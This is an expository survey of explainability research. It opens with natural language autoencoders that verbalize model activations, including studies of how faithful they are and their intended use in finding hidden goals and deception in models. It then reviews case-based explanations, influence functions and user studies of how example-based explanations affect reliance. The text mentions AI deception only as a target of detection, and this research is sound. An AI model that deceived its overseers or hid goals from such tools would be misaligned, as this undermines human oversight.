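A good reconstruction would not guarantee true descriptions, either. In a robustness study from the summer of 2026, researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses about what a model might be thinking, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the two reconstructed almost equally well, with FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. But a language model that checked their claims against the text judged only 7.6 percent of the first autoencoder's claims and 0.7 percent of the second's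 to be accurate. The first autoencoder's accuracy had fallen from 21 percent at the start of training.

In the same study, training could remove material that did not help reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within the first eighth of training. False claims can survive if they help the reconstructor, for example because they share a theme with the text. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word is especially useful for rebuilding the activation. The study used a small model and only a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. Claims from the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 are far more accurate, and 64 percent of those about themes and 24 percent of those about details were judged correct. However, its FVE is lower, at 0.61.

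Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter by changing them one at a time and rebuilding the activation from the edited description. In a publicly released autoencoder, the reconstruction depended on only about 2 percent of the specific claims. This is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstruction depended mostly on the general meaning. Editing a theme is therefore more likely to change the model's state than correcting a name or a number.

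In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the content of every activation, the verbalizer and the reconstructor also developed private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Editing a coded word could change the model in ways a reader would not expect from the word's ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes in their own autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

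Even an accurate description may leave out what a user most wants to know. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a state and explaining what it does. For example, a description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Only the second claim explains what the state does, but the first may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the description can still score high if the second is false.

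*Would this change your answer?* tested whether the descriptions help predict a model's behaviour. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI predictor read the conversation and judged whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour. Giving it descriptions of the model's activations as well did not improve its judgements. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

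### Attempts to make the descriptions more reliable

Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong and advises people to read them for themes and confirm important findings by other methods. Developers can check a quotation against the text, or a suspicion about training data against the data. But Šekrst and Geld object that developers have no known truth to check against when they look for hidden goals and deception in a real model, which the tool is supposed to reveal.

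Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by producing vague descriptions, with phrases such as "likely university setting". The reward covers only claims checkable against the text or its likely continuation, so it does not directly make claims about the model's reasoning more truthful.

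Bazzani and Mossing also present evidence that the descriptions convey information the model does not report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text for almost every wording of the question. Another test involved determining whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements raised this score, perhaps because activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

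*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs the source text from an activation. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstructed text, which users can inspect. The system scored up to 17.1 points higher than the best earlier method at recovering the general meaning and up to 9.3 points higher at recovering details.

### Who can make an edit

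Changing a model's internal state by editing a text description of it requires reading the model's activations and adding numbers to them while it runs. This takes access to the model's weights. Anthropic has that access for Claude but its customers don't, so they can edit their messages to Claude but not a description of its internal state.

For open models, anyone with suitable hardware can make these edits, and Anthropic has released its training code and several trained autoencoders. Training a new one takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, the main phase took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Running one is also slow, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. VERS avoids some of this computation by reusing a small model's direction in larger ones, but the operator still needs the larger model's weights.

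Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal workings of AI models, offers descriptions of two open models' internal states without any installation. According to Lin and Chanin (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, visitors can make what-if queries about these states by editing their own messages and the model's replies, for instance changing "cat" to "dog", and then reading a new description for the chosen word. Lin and Chanin do not mention any way to edit the description itself and send the change back into the model.

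## Similar past cases as reasons for decisions about people

If a computer system refuses someone cheap car insurance or rates them as likely to commit another crime, they cannot inspect or edit its internal state. But the operator can show them the record of a similar person from its training data. People also reason from similar cases, as when an estate agent prices a house by what similar houses sold for. Two experiments tested how people respond when the comparison is with another person.

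### Claire and Iliana

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) describes a fictional insurance customer called Sarah. She is 35, has driven for 17 years and drives 800 miles a month, with 20 percent of her driving at night. She breaks the speed limit about once every two months and has had one accident, which was not her fault. A computer has denied her the cheapest premium. The insurer tells her the decision was based on thousands of similar past cases and describes one of them, a customer called Claire. Claire was 38, had driven for 18 years and drove 850 miles a month. She made a quarter of her trips at night and occasionally broke the speed limit. The following year, she was involved in an accident.

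*Explaining Models* (2019), by Jonathan Dodge and four co-authors, used a real model that predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. Its training data came from COMPAS, a set of defendants' records that researchers often use to study fairness. To explain a prediction, a program counted the people in the training data whose features were identical to the defendant's. For a defendant called Iliana, it found ten such people, six of whom had reoffended.

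Sarah sees a full profile but only one outcome, so she can't tell which part of the profile mattered. Claire drove more than Sarah and drove more at night, so a rule based on either difference would fit the outcome. Iliana sees more outcomes but can't tell which of the shared features raised her risk. Both texts also report what past people did rather than what the model predicted for them, whereas the similar case in the loan example at least showed how the lender had treated someone else.

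### How fair people found the comparisons

Binns and colleagues compared the Claire text with three other styles of explanation. An "input influence" text listed how strongly each factor counted for or against the person. A "sensitivity" text stated how much a factor would have to differ for the decision to change, and a "demographic" text gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation. The researchers invented all the texts because they were studying how people judge a decision, not how well an explanation conveys a model's logic. The stories concerned insurance, loans, promotions, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and each ended badly for its subject. Participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

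The style of explanation mattered mainly when people could compare several styles. In one online study, 325 participants in five groups each saw 12 stories, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. Style made a significant difference only to whether people thought the loan process was fair and the system had considered appropriate factors. In another study, 65 participants read about a person whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. Participants rated the decisions explained with similar cases as less fair, and as based on less appropriate factors, than those explained with a sensitivity text. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. They only occasionally rated decisions explained with cases worse than those explained in the other two styles.

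Interviews with 19 people suggest some reasons. One participant, discussing a promotion case, objected that "just because Joel performed badly in the end" did not mean that Jing would. Another thought a lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". People also wanted something they could act on. One participant approved of a sensitivity text that told an applicant he would have got the loan with £2,000 more income. Sarah could drive less at night, but she cannot tell whether that would help.

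In *Explaining Models*, 160 crowd workers judged the fairness of the reoffending predictions, with explanations in the same four styles. They also rated cases lowest, although the differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Some complained that a case showed little about how the algorithm reached its conclusion, and others thought there was too little evidence. One objected that the program had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended.

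An explanation can be useful even if people rate it poorly. If the data only weakly support a prediction about a defendant, for example, it helps people to see an explanation that makes them doubt it. The insurer could have seemed fairer to Sarah by leaving out Claire and writing something more soothing.

### When the cases contradict the decision

The 2019 study used a real model, so the researchers could count how often the cases failed to support the prediction. For 16 percent of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the model predicted. For 24 percent, the support was weak. A defendant in the first group might read that the model predicts she will reoffend, and that four of the ten people identical to her did.

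This can happen because the model does not use the records of those ten people when it makes a prediction. During training, a logistic regression sets one weight for each factor to fit the whole dataset. If young people and people with many past convictions reoffend more often overall, the model predicts a high risk for a young person with many convictions, regardless of what the few people with that exact profile did.

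The contradiction does not prove that the prediction is wrong, because ten people are a small sample. If people with a certain profile reoffend 60 percent of the time, four or fewer will reoffend in about one in six random groups of ten. The model may be right to rely on the thousands of other records instead. If it does, the ten identical people are not the reason for the prediction, and an explanation that presents them as the reason is unfaithful even when most of them did reoffend.

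### Dodge's case against cases

In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) argues against a method he had helped to test three years earlier. He conjectures that designers should show similar cases as an explanation only if the model itself decides by nearest neighbours or in some similar way. Few models do. In 2021 figures from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, nearest neighbours was too rare to have its own category and accounted for at most 3.3 percent of use. For any other model, a list of neighbours implies a comparison the model never made, and Dodge said in a talk that a designer who shows one is "lying to people".

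He starts with users' dislike of cases, citing both experiments and a later one in which examples persuaded people to follow even incorrect advice. He also cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, which found fewer than five with adequate user tests. The evidence for dislike is weaker than he suggests. He says cases were the worst of the four styles in both studies, but in the first they did consistently worse only than sensitivity texts, and mostly when people saw the styles side by side. The differences in his own study were marginal.

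His argument about distance does not depend on ratings. To call two people similar, a program has to measure how far apart their records are, but the same distance can matter more or less depending on where the records lie. Under Rule A in the loan example, the lender refuses two applicants with clean records and incomes of 22 and 27 thousand. Two applicants with clean records and incomes of 28 and 33 thousand are just as far apart, but the lender refuses the first and approves the second because the threshold is 30 thousand.

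The distance between two cases also depends on what the records contain. A chess program has the whole board, so similar positions may well require similar moves. An insurer has a few facts about each driver and probably nothing about her drinking or her taste for risk. If it had those facts, it might find that Claire is a poor match for Sarah and that someone else is a good one. Dodge thinks missing information probably harms every kind of explanation, but harms case-based explanations most because they rely entirely on distance.

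An auditor may want to know whether a system is fit for its purpose, but even a closely matching past case is weak evidence of this, because a single example cannot prove a general claim. A counterexample does not settle the question either, since a classifier that is right 99.9 percent of the time still makes some mistakes. Dodge compares a similar case to the bank robber Willie Sutton's supposed explanation that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". Both are true facts about the surroundings of a decision. Sutton's answer describes banks, but it does not reveal how he came to act, as "I wanted the money" would, or justify the robberies, which would require showing that robbing banks was a good thing to do.

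His last objection is a practical one, that the operator must still have the training data and be allowed to show it. If a delivery robot botches a delivery to a customer called Alice, it is doubtful that she should see other people's parcel records. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination of details such as birth date, gender and area can identify someone.

Dodge also identifies three things an explanation can draw on: the person, the training data and the decision boundary. A case relates the person to the training data but leaves out the boundary. A sensitivity text relates the person to the boundary, for example by stating that the model would have predicted reoffending if the defendant had been in her thirties. The refused neighbour in the loan example also left out the boundary, which is why it fitted both rules.

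### Leake's reply

Leake answered Dodge's criticism the same year in *Case-Based Explanation* (2022). Dodge had exempted case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which programs solve new problems by retrieving and adapting solutions to old ones. Leake, who works in that field, argues that cases can explain other systems too, if designers meet certain conditions.

He replies that users disliked case-based explanations because Binns and colleagues tested them in a setting where they were bound to do badly. Reasoning from cases assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, but accidents depend heavily on chance, so participants were right to be sceptical about Claire's case. He expects cases to work better for tasks such as valuing property. Participants also doubted that the insurer had enough past customers to draw on, so a designer should explain how well the stored cases cover the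 range of possible cases.

Leake grants that distance between cases can mislead and that records may omit important features. But researchers have found workable measures of similarity in many fields, and a system can explain the measure it uses. He also accepts that an earlier case cannot prove an answer right, though it can give some assurance if the case is accurate and similar problems really do have similar answers. A user who knows the field can judge whether the comparison holds. He concedes that there has been little research on privacy, and adds that other kinds of explanation have drawbacks too, such as revealing a company's trade secrets.

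He then distinguishes four ways of explaining a decision by similar cases. They differ in whether the similarity measure is tied to the factors the model uses, and in whether the system explains why it treats the cases as similar.

| | Similarity left unexplained | Similarity explained |
|---|---|---|
| Measure independent of the model | Basic variant, the target of Dodge's criticism | User can judge the comparison, but not the model |
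| Measure tied to the model's factors | Cases reflect what the model responds to | Cases reflect what the model responds to, and the user can see how |

According to Leake, any of the four can support trust in a particular answer, but only the two in the bottom row can support trust in the system.

Leake's reply supports using similar cases to value houses more than to judge people. Whether someone will repay a loan, reoffend or do well in a new job also depends on chance and on facts that nobody recorded, so similar cases are a doubtful basis for these decisions by Leake's own condition. Tying the similarity measure to the model's factors shows something about which factors count, but not where the threshold lies.

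### Choosing cases by the model's own measure

The tied variants already existed in the form of twin systems. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) defines them as a neural network paired with a case-based system that uses the same dataset. The network makes the prediction. A program then extracts the weight that the network gives to each feature, and the case-based twin uses these weights to find the nearest neighbours:

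distance² = *w*₁(*x*₁ − *c*₁)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *c*₂)² + …

Here *x*₁ and *c*₁ are the values of the first feature for the new person and the stored case, and *w*₁ is that feature's weight.

The weights can change which case the user sees. The loan applicant has an income of 28 thousand and no missed payments. One earlier applicant, P, had the same income but two missed payments. Another, Q, earned 38 thousand and had missed none. With income counted in tens of thousands and equal weights for both features, the squared distance is 4 for P and 1 for Q, so the applicant sees Q. If the network gives missed payments a tenth of the weight it gives income, the distance for P falls to 0.4 and she sees P instead. She could infer that missing payments has little effect on this network's output only if she knew about Q and how the system chose between them.

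Much therefore depends on how well the extracted weights describe the network. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* notes that only a handful of earlier papers had seriously examined how best to obtain them. A single set of weights also cannot describe a network in which a feature matters for some people but not others.

Another technique marks what the two cases have in common. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, developed it for image classifiers. In one example, a network labels a picture of a pie decorated with lemons "lemon". The explanation shows the pie beside a training image of a lemon, with a box around the matching part of each. The main version works as follows:

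1. It finds the region of the new image that contributed most to the label.
2. It retrieves the 50 nearest training images, by the distance between the network's internal representations.
3. It searches those images for the region whose representation is closest to the first one, skipping regions that mattered little to the network.
4. It draws a box around both regions.

The third step is meant to locate where the network learned the feature. To test this, Kenny and colleagues covered regions of this kind in the training images and trained the networks further. In one test on bird photographs, a network's accuracy fell to 46 percent when they covered the selected regions and to 62 percent when they covered random ones, so regions like these matter to the network. The test doesn't show that the network learned about lemons from the particular lemon on the screen, since training on thousands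 of images adjusted the same parameters.

The boxes had a small effect on people's ratings. In one study, 163 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether labels were correct. The researchers used 24 wrong labels in two sets. In one set, the boxes raised the average rating for ambiguous images from 2.83 to 3.04, which the researchers found only after sorting the images by how people had rated them. They interpret the increase as better judgement, because the box shows viewers that the network based its label on the lemons, but it also means that the boxes made wrong labels seem more correct.

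For records about people, the equivalent would be marking the low income in both the applicant's file and the earlier one. She would learn about as much from this as from the sentence "your income is too low".

In all these systems, as in the loan example, the cases do not affect the decision, so removing a misleading case changes only what the user sees.

### Letting the cases decide

*How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of twin systems, excludes a design in which the network only supplies features and the case-based part makes the prediction. This design meets Dodge's condition because the cases determine the prediction. Su, Li and Lease (2023) applied it to modern language models in *Wrapper Boxes*.

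A neural classifier turns its input into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a label. Su and colleagues train the network as usual and then replace the last layer. In one version, the new classifier finds the five training examples whose lists are closest to that of the new input and takes a majority vote of their labels. These five examples are a faithful explanation of the new classifier's prediction because their labels alone determine it. They don't explain the original network, which can give a different label.

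Su and colleagues tested the neighbour vote with three language models on detecting toxic statements and on labelling the sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the dataset that Camburu and her co-authors had built. The vote changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. However, the kinds of mistakes can shift even when overall accuracy barely changes. With one of the models, the vote caught 68 percent of the toxic statements, while the original network had caught 74 percent.

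Su and colleagues also respond to the criticism that people dislike explanations that cite past cases. They point out that none of the case-based systems in the earlier studies gave faithful explanations. This is true, but faithfulness may not make people like these explanations more. The people who read about Claire could not tell whether her record had influenced the decision, and a faithful system could have produced the same message. Su and colleagues did not run a user study.

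Faithfulness also depends on showing all the cases that counted towards the decision. Nobody will read hundreds of neighbours, so a system that uses that many has to show a selection. Su and colleagues suggest choosing examples whose majority matches the decision, to avoid confusing people. But if three of five neighbours were refused and two were approved, showing only the nearest refused applicant would hide how close the vote was. The insurer's message about Claire has the same problem, since it mentions thousands of cases and describes one.

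### Deleting a record

When cases decide, removing one can change the decision. Suppose a lender uses a vote of five neighbours, and the records closest to an applicant are these:

| Record, nearest first | Label | Votes at first | Votes after deletion of record 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | yes | deleted |
| 2 | approve | yes | yes |
| 3 | refuse | yes | yes |
| 4 | refuse | yes | yes |
| 5 | approve | yes | yes |
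| 6 | approve | no | yes |

At first, three of the five votes from the most similar past cases are for refusal. The applicant finds that record 1 belongs to someone whose default was a clerical error, and the lender deletes it. Record 6 moves into the top five, and the decision changes to approval by three votes to two, without any retraining. If the lender instead corrected record 1's label from "refuse" to "approve", the decision would change without record 6.

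This change lasts, because record 1 can no longer count against anyone else. But it affects only applicants who would have had record 1 among their five nearest records, whereas moving an income threshold affects everyone on either side of it.

Deleting one training example rarely flips a decision, because the record that takes its place in the vote often has the same label. Su and colleagues measured how many training examples they had to remove to flip a decision. They compared the neighbour vote with a decision tree, in which the training examples that reach the same end point vote on the label. They also tested an earlier method that estimates which examples to remove from a logistic regression.

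| Method | Toxic statements: decisions flipped | Median removed | e-SNLI: decisions flipped | Median removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Logistic regression, with estimated removals | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |

The neighbour vote is the only one of these for which the search always succeeded. Each search took less than a second, since the program only has to move down a ranked list. But an applicant would have no realistic chance of discrediting 211 records. The number is still informative, because a decision that survives the removal of 200 records has much broader support than one that depends on a single clerical error.

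The applicant also needs the lender to agree to delete the record, and the lender has good reason to be selective. Su and colleagues present the method as a basis for contesting decisions, and some grounds for doing so are strong. For example, Sarah was not at fault in her accident, and if Claire was not at fault in hers either, Sarah could reasonably ask the insurer to stop counting Claire's accident against her. But wanting a different result is not a valid ground, and a lender that deleted records on request would soon approve everyone who asked.

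Deleting a record also leaves some of its influence in place. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions affect only the vote, and that the network learned its representations from all the training data. Suppose the lender's old records included many unfair refusals in one district, and the network learned from them to place people from that district close together. After record 1 is deleted, the distances that made it a neighbour remain, so the next five records may come from the same district for the same reason. To remove the record's influence completely, the lender would have to retrain the network without it. All the distances could then shift, and the applicant might get five different neighbours and another refusal.

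The applicant cannot see any of this in the five records. Wrapper boxes let her see and contest every record that counted in the vote, but the logic of the rule that selected those records stays hidden in the network's unnamed features.

### Estimating what a deletion would do

For an ordinary neural network, the only sure way to find out what a training example contributed is to delete it and train the network again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed a way to estimate the result without retraining, using a technique from statistics. If *n* is the number of training examples, the estimate for deleting example *z* is:

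change in the error on *x* ≈ ∇*L*(*x*) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) ÷ *n*

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the model's error on *z* responds to a small change in each parameter, and ∇*L*(*x*) does the same for the case being explained. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the average error curves as the parameters move. Multiplying the gradient for *z* by the inverse of *H* gives an estimate of how the parameters would shift if *z* were deleted. A positive result means that deleting *z* would make the model worse at *x*, so *z* supported the prediction. The formula assumes a simpler kind of model than a neural network, though Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be informative. It also assumes that the parameters change only slightly. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group of examples can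 shift the parameters a long way, which makes the estimate inaccurate. The failed method in the last row of the table above used influence functions to choose which examples to remove. Su and colleagues think it was at a disadvantage because one dataset had skewed labels and the other had three labels, while its inventors had reported strong results on balanced data with two.

Researchers now apply such estimates to large language models, and software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) supports this. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests. One checks whether the scores predict what happens when researchers retrain models on random parts of the data. The other checks whether the scores pick out training texts already known to support a fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark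 covering data selection, toxic text filtering and fact tracing, in which the best method varied with the task.

A training text's high score can also mislead in the same way as a similar case. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a text may score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the model's output, and that earlier studies of language models did not check for this. If a model gives a legal answer and the top-scoring text is a court judgment, the judgment may have scored highly because of the law in it or only because of its style.

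Influence scores do not reliably predict the effect of deleting a training example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing examples or changing their weight. Its own experiments compare deleting the influential examples, giving them more weight and rewriting the responses they contain. All three require further training, so a developer can use them, but someone who objects to an answer in a chat cannot. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge data attribution methods by whether they improve decisions about training data. It adds that the examples that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

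## Examples compared with rules: the insulin-dose experiment

A person can dislike an explanation, as many readers of Claire's and Iliana's stories did, and still learn from it. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compares what people learn from similar cases with what they learn from explicit rules. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes, which requires regular doses of insulin. The right dose depends on things like exercise and sleep, so a computer system advised them before each meal to take more or less than usual.

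### One piece of advice, explained twice

The paper introduces the two styles with advice that depends on the weather.

- **As a rule:** It is below 10 degrees, so the system advises a lower dose. Above 30 degrees, it would have advised a normal one.
- **As examples:** It is 8 degrees today, and the system advises a lower dose. It gave the same advice yesterday at 7 degrees, and that proved correct. Two months ago, at 31 degrees, it advised a normal dose, and that proved correct too.

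The two past days lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so they are more informative than the single refused applicant in the loan example. Still, they show only that the advice changes somewhere between 8 and 31 degrees. The rule is slightly more informative, but it also leaves out the advice at 20 degrees.

The system in the experiments was fictitious and followed rules that the researchers had written. Six factors could affect the dose.

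| Factor | Effect on dose | Correct rule, which the system followed in experiment 1 | System's rule in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | lower | more than 1 unit | same |
| Planned exercise | lower | more than 17 minutes | more than 20 minutes |
| Illness | lower | diarrhoea and nausea | same |
| Sleep | higher | less than 6 hours | same |
| Temperature | higher | above 26 °C | above 31 °C |
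| Expected tension | higher | above 3 (a little tense) | above 4 (quite tense) |

Three more factors (water, caffeine and mood) had no effect and served as distractions. Each situation listed three of the nine factors.

### Naming the factor and predicting the advice

The first experiment tested how well people understood the system. Its 45 participants were in three groups, which received rules, examples or no explanation. In each of 18 learning trials, participants read a situation, the system's advice and any explanation their group received, and chose a dose. They then read 30 new situations without advice or explanations. For each one, they predicted the system's advice and picked the factor they thought would decide it.

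People who read rules identified the deciding factor more often than the other two groups (p < 0.001). People who read examples did no better than those who read no explanation (p = 0.796). The group without explanations picked the right factor nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Van der Waa and his co-authors suspect that the situations were too intuitive, since most people can guess that four hours' sleep matters more than a glass of water.

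Neither style significantly improved predictions of the advice (p = 0.264). The paper gives the same test statistic for this result as for the naming of factors, which must be a misprint because the two p-values are so different. The lack of a difference is still plausible, because all three groups had seen the system's advice 18 times and could learn from it directly. Most participants who had received explanations also said the explanations were hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

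Participants given rules rated their own understanding of the system higher than participants given no explanations did (p = 0.001). The ratings of those given examples did not differ significantly from the no-explanation group's (p = 0.283). Across all participants, however, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people predicted the advice or named the factor. Judging by the ratings alone, one would have concluded that rules help people predict the system.

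*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also found that people could predict an AI's decisions well without being able to state its rule, and vice versa. Participants learned to predict how the AI would sort items into two classes. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80 percent of its decisions correctly, only 12 could state its rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In another condition, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but nine of them predicted fewer than 80 percent of the decisions correctly. Testing only one of these abilities can therefore underestimate or overestimate what people learned from an explanation.

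### Following a system that is often wrong

The second experiment tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow advice. Another 45 people used a system with three of its thresholds set too high, so it would, for example, give wrong advice for a day at 28 degrees. In the 18 learning trials, the system gave correct advice 12 times, and participants found out after each decision whether they had been right. In the 30 test trials, they saw the advice, with an explanation if their group received one, and chose a dose.

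People given either style of explanation followed the advice more often than people given none (p = 0.049 for rules and p < 0.001 for examples). The figure for rules is borderline. It also excludes one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time, and this exclusion affected the results. Examples seemed more persuasive than rules, as the researchers had expected, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

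Neither rules nor examples significantly increased the number of correct decisions (p = 0.192). Following good advice more often helps, but the participants could not reliably tell good advice from bad. Someone who always followed this system would have been wrong a third of the time, and a real patient who did so could come to harm.

### How much the experiments can establish

With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could probably detect only large effects, so the lack of a measured improvement in prediction or decisions is weak evidence that none exists. The participants were healthy, although 16 had a friend or relative with diabetes. Patients with years of experience might use the same explanations differently.

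The design also favoured rules because the system ran on thresholds. The rules could give its logic directly, while the examples only illustrated it. For a neural network, someone would first have to extract a rule, which might not be faithful to the network. The researchers also wrote every explanation by hand and assumed that a real system could pick out the one factor that mattered. They acknowledge that examples might have done better with more learning trials, since it takes time to work out a boundary from cases.

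A larger study of loan decisions also found that the explanations people understand best are not always the most helpful. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight applications. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. Participants found the counterfactuals less understandable, but seeing them improved overall accuracy. Cau and Spano also cite their earlier experiment on stock trading, in which people followed wrong AI predictions made with high confidence more often when shown examples than when shown rules or lists of important features.

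### Examples that helped

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found the opposite, that examples helped people recognize when an AI was wrong. Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half judged someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone and later the same cases with an AI's help. For half of these, they saw a feature-based explanation, which marked how strongly each fact or word had counted. For the other half, they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

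| Share of correct answers | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The neighbours mostly helped by showing participants the AI's earlier mistakes. When the AI was wrong about the present case, participants reached the right answer in 20 of 23 cases if it had also been wrong about both neighbours, but in only 9 of 33 if it had been right about both. The AI was never wrong about both neighbours in the cases it got right, so two mistakes were a reliable warning here. Some participants also picked up clues about the task itself. One rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same kind of sophisticated art venues as the two neighbouring biographies, which both described professors.

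This difference probably explains much of the disagreement with the insulin study. There, the system had been right on both past days, so the examples could only make it more credible. The neighbours in the 2023 study were shown with the AI's successes and failures, so participants learned something about when to doubt the AI without needing to know its rule.

Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory, and many of the participants had experience with machine learning. They also deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. On ordinary data, the income model was right 81 percent of the time and the profession model 75 percent. If participants had been as accurate on right and wrong predictions there as they were in the study, they would have scored about 81 percent on income and 76 percent on professions with examples, compared with 73 percent on both tasks with feature-based explanations.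 The scores with examples are hardly better than those of the AI alone.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as related to baseball, and told them after each prediction which label it had chosen. Everyone saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. From the second block on, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, measured using the classifier's internal features. In the last block, this group predicted 14.3 of the 20 labels correctly, against 12.8 for the others.

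The improvement is clear, but the scores are modest. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so a person who always assumed it was right would have scored 14. Participants who saw the neighbours did better than the others when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier was about to choose, but when few did, the neighbours misled them and they did worse.

They also became worse at recognizing baseball themselves. Before seeing the neighbours, this group identified 98.9 percent of the photographs correctly. In the next two blocks, it identified 92.4 and 93.4 percent, while the other group stayed at about 98 percent. For one photograph, only 56 percent of those who saw neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99 percent of those who did not. Explaining a classifier's errors to people can apparently lead them to make the same errors, which would be a serious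 drawback for a doctor who is supposed to catch a system's mistakes.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a program that drives a simulated racing car, with two groups of 25 users. Examples of situations representative of the program's behavior helped people anticipate its failures, but people did not feel more confident overall.

### Typical cases and look-alikes

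The choice of examples also affects what people conclude. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognize objects that people draw. When the network failed, some users saw typical drawings from the training data, and others saw drawings that resembled their own.

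Users who saw typical drawings felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. The look-alikes did not always improve users' opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limits and surprised people. If so, the look-alikes may have been more informative than the typical drawings. The study measured what users felt they understood, and the insulin experiment shows that this can differ from what they can do.

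QuickDraw users already knew that the network had failed, but in other settings users have to notice the error themselves, and seeing similar cases can make that harder. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked 349 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a neural network's labels for handwritten digits were correct. Some participants also saw the three nearest training images for each digit. If the network had labelled a 6 as a 0, for instance, they might see three 0s that looked much like 6s.

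These examples made wrong labels seem more correct, raising their average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in another. Ratings of right labels stayed the same. People still recognized most errors. Their trust in the system depended on how many mistakes they saw, and the examples did not raise it. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples made the errors look consistent with flawed training data. If so, viewers may have learned something true about the network while becoming more lenient towards its mistakes.

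English-speaking adults are experts at reading digits. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with 96 people, using both familiar digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script they could not read. With the Kannada digits, participants took longer and found it harder to tell right labels from wrong ones. Similar cases therefore helped less with the unfamiliar digits, even though participants needed more help with them.

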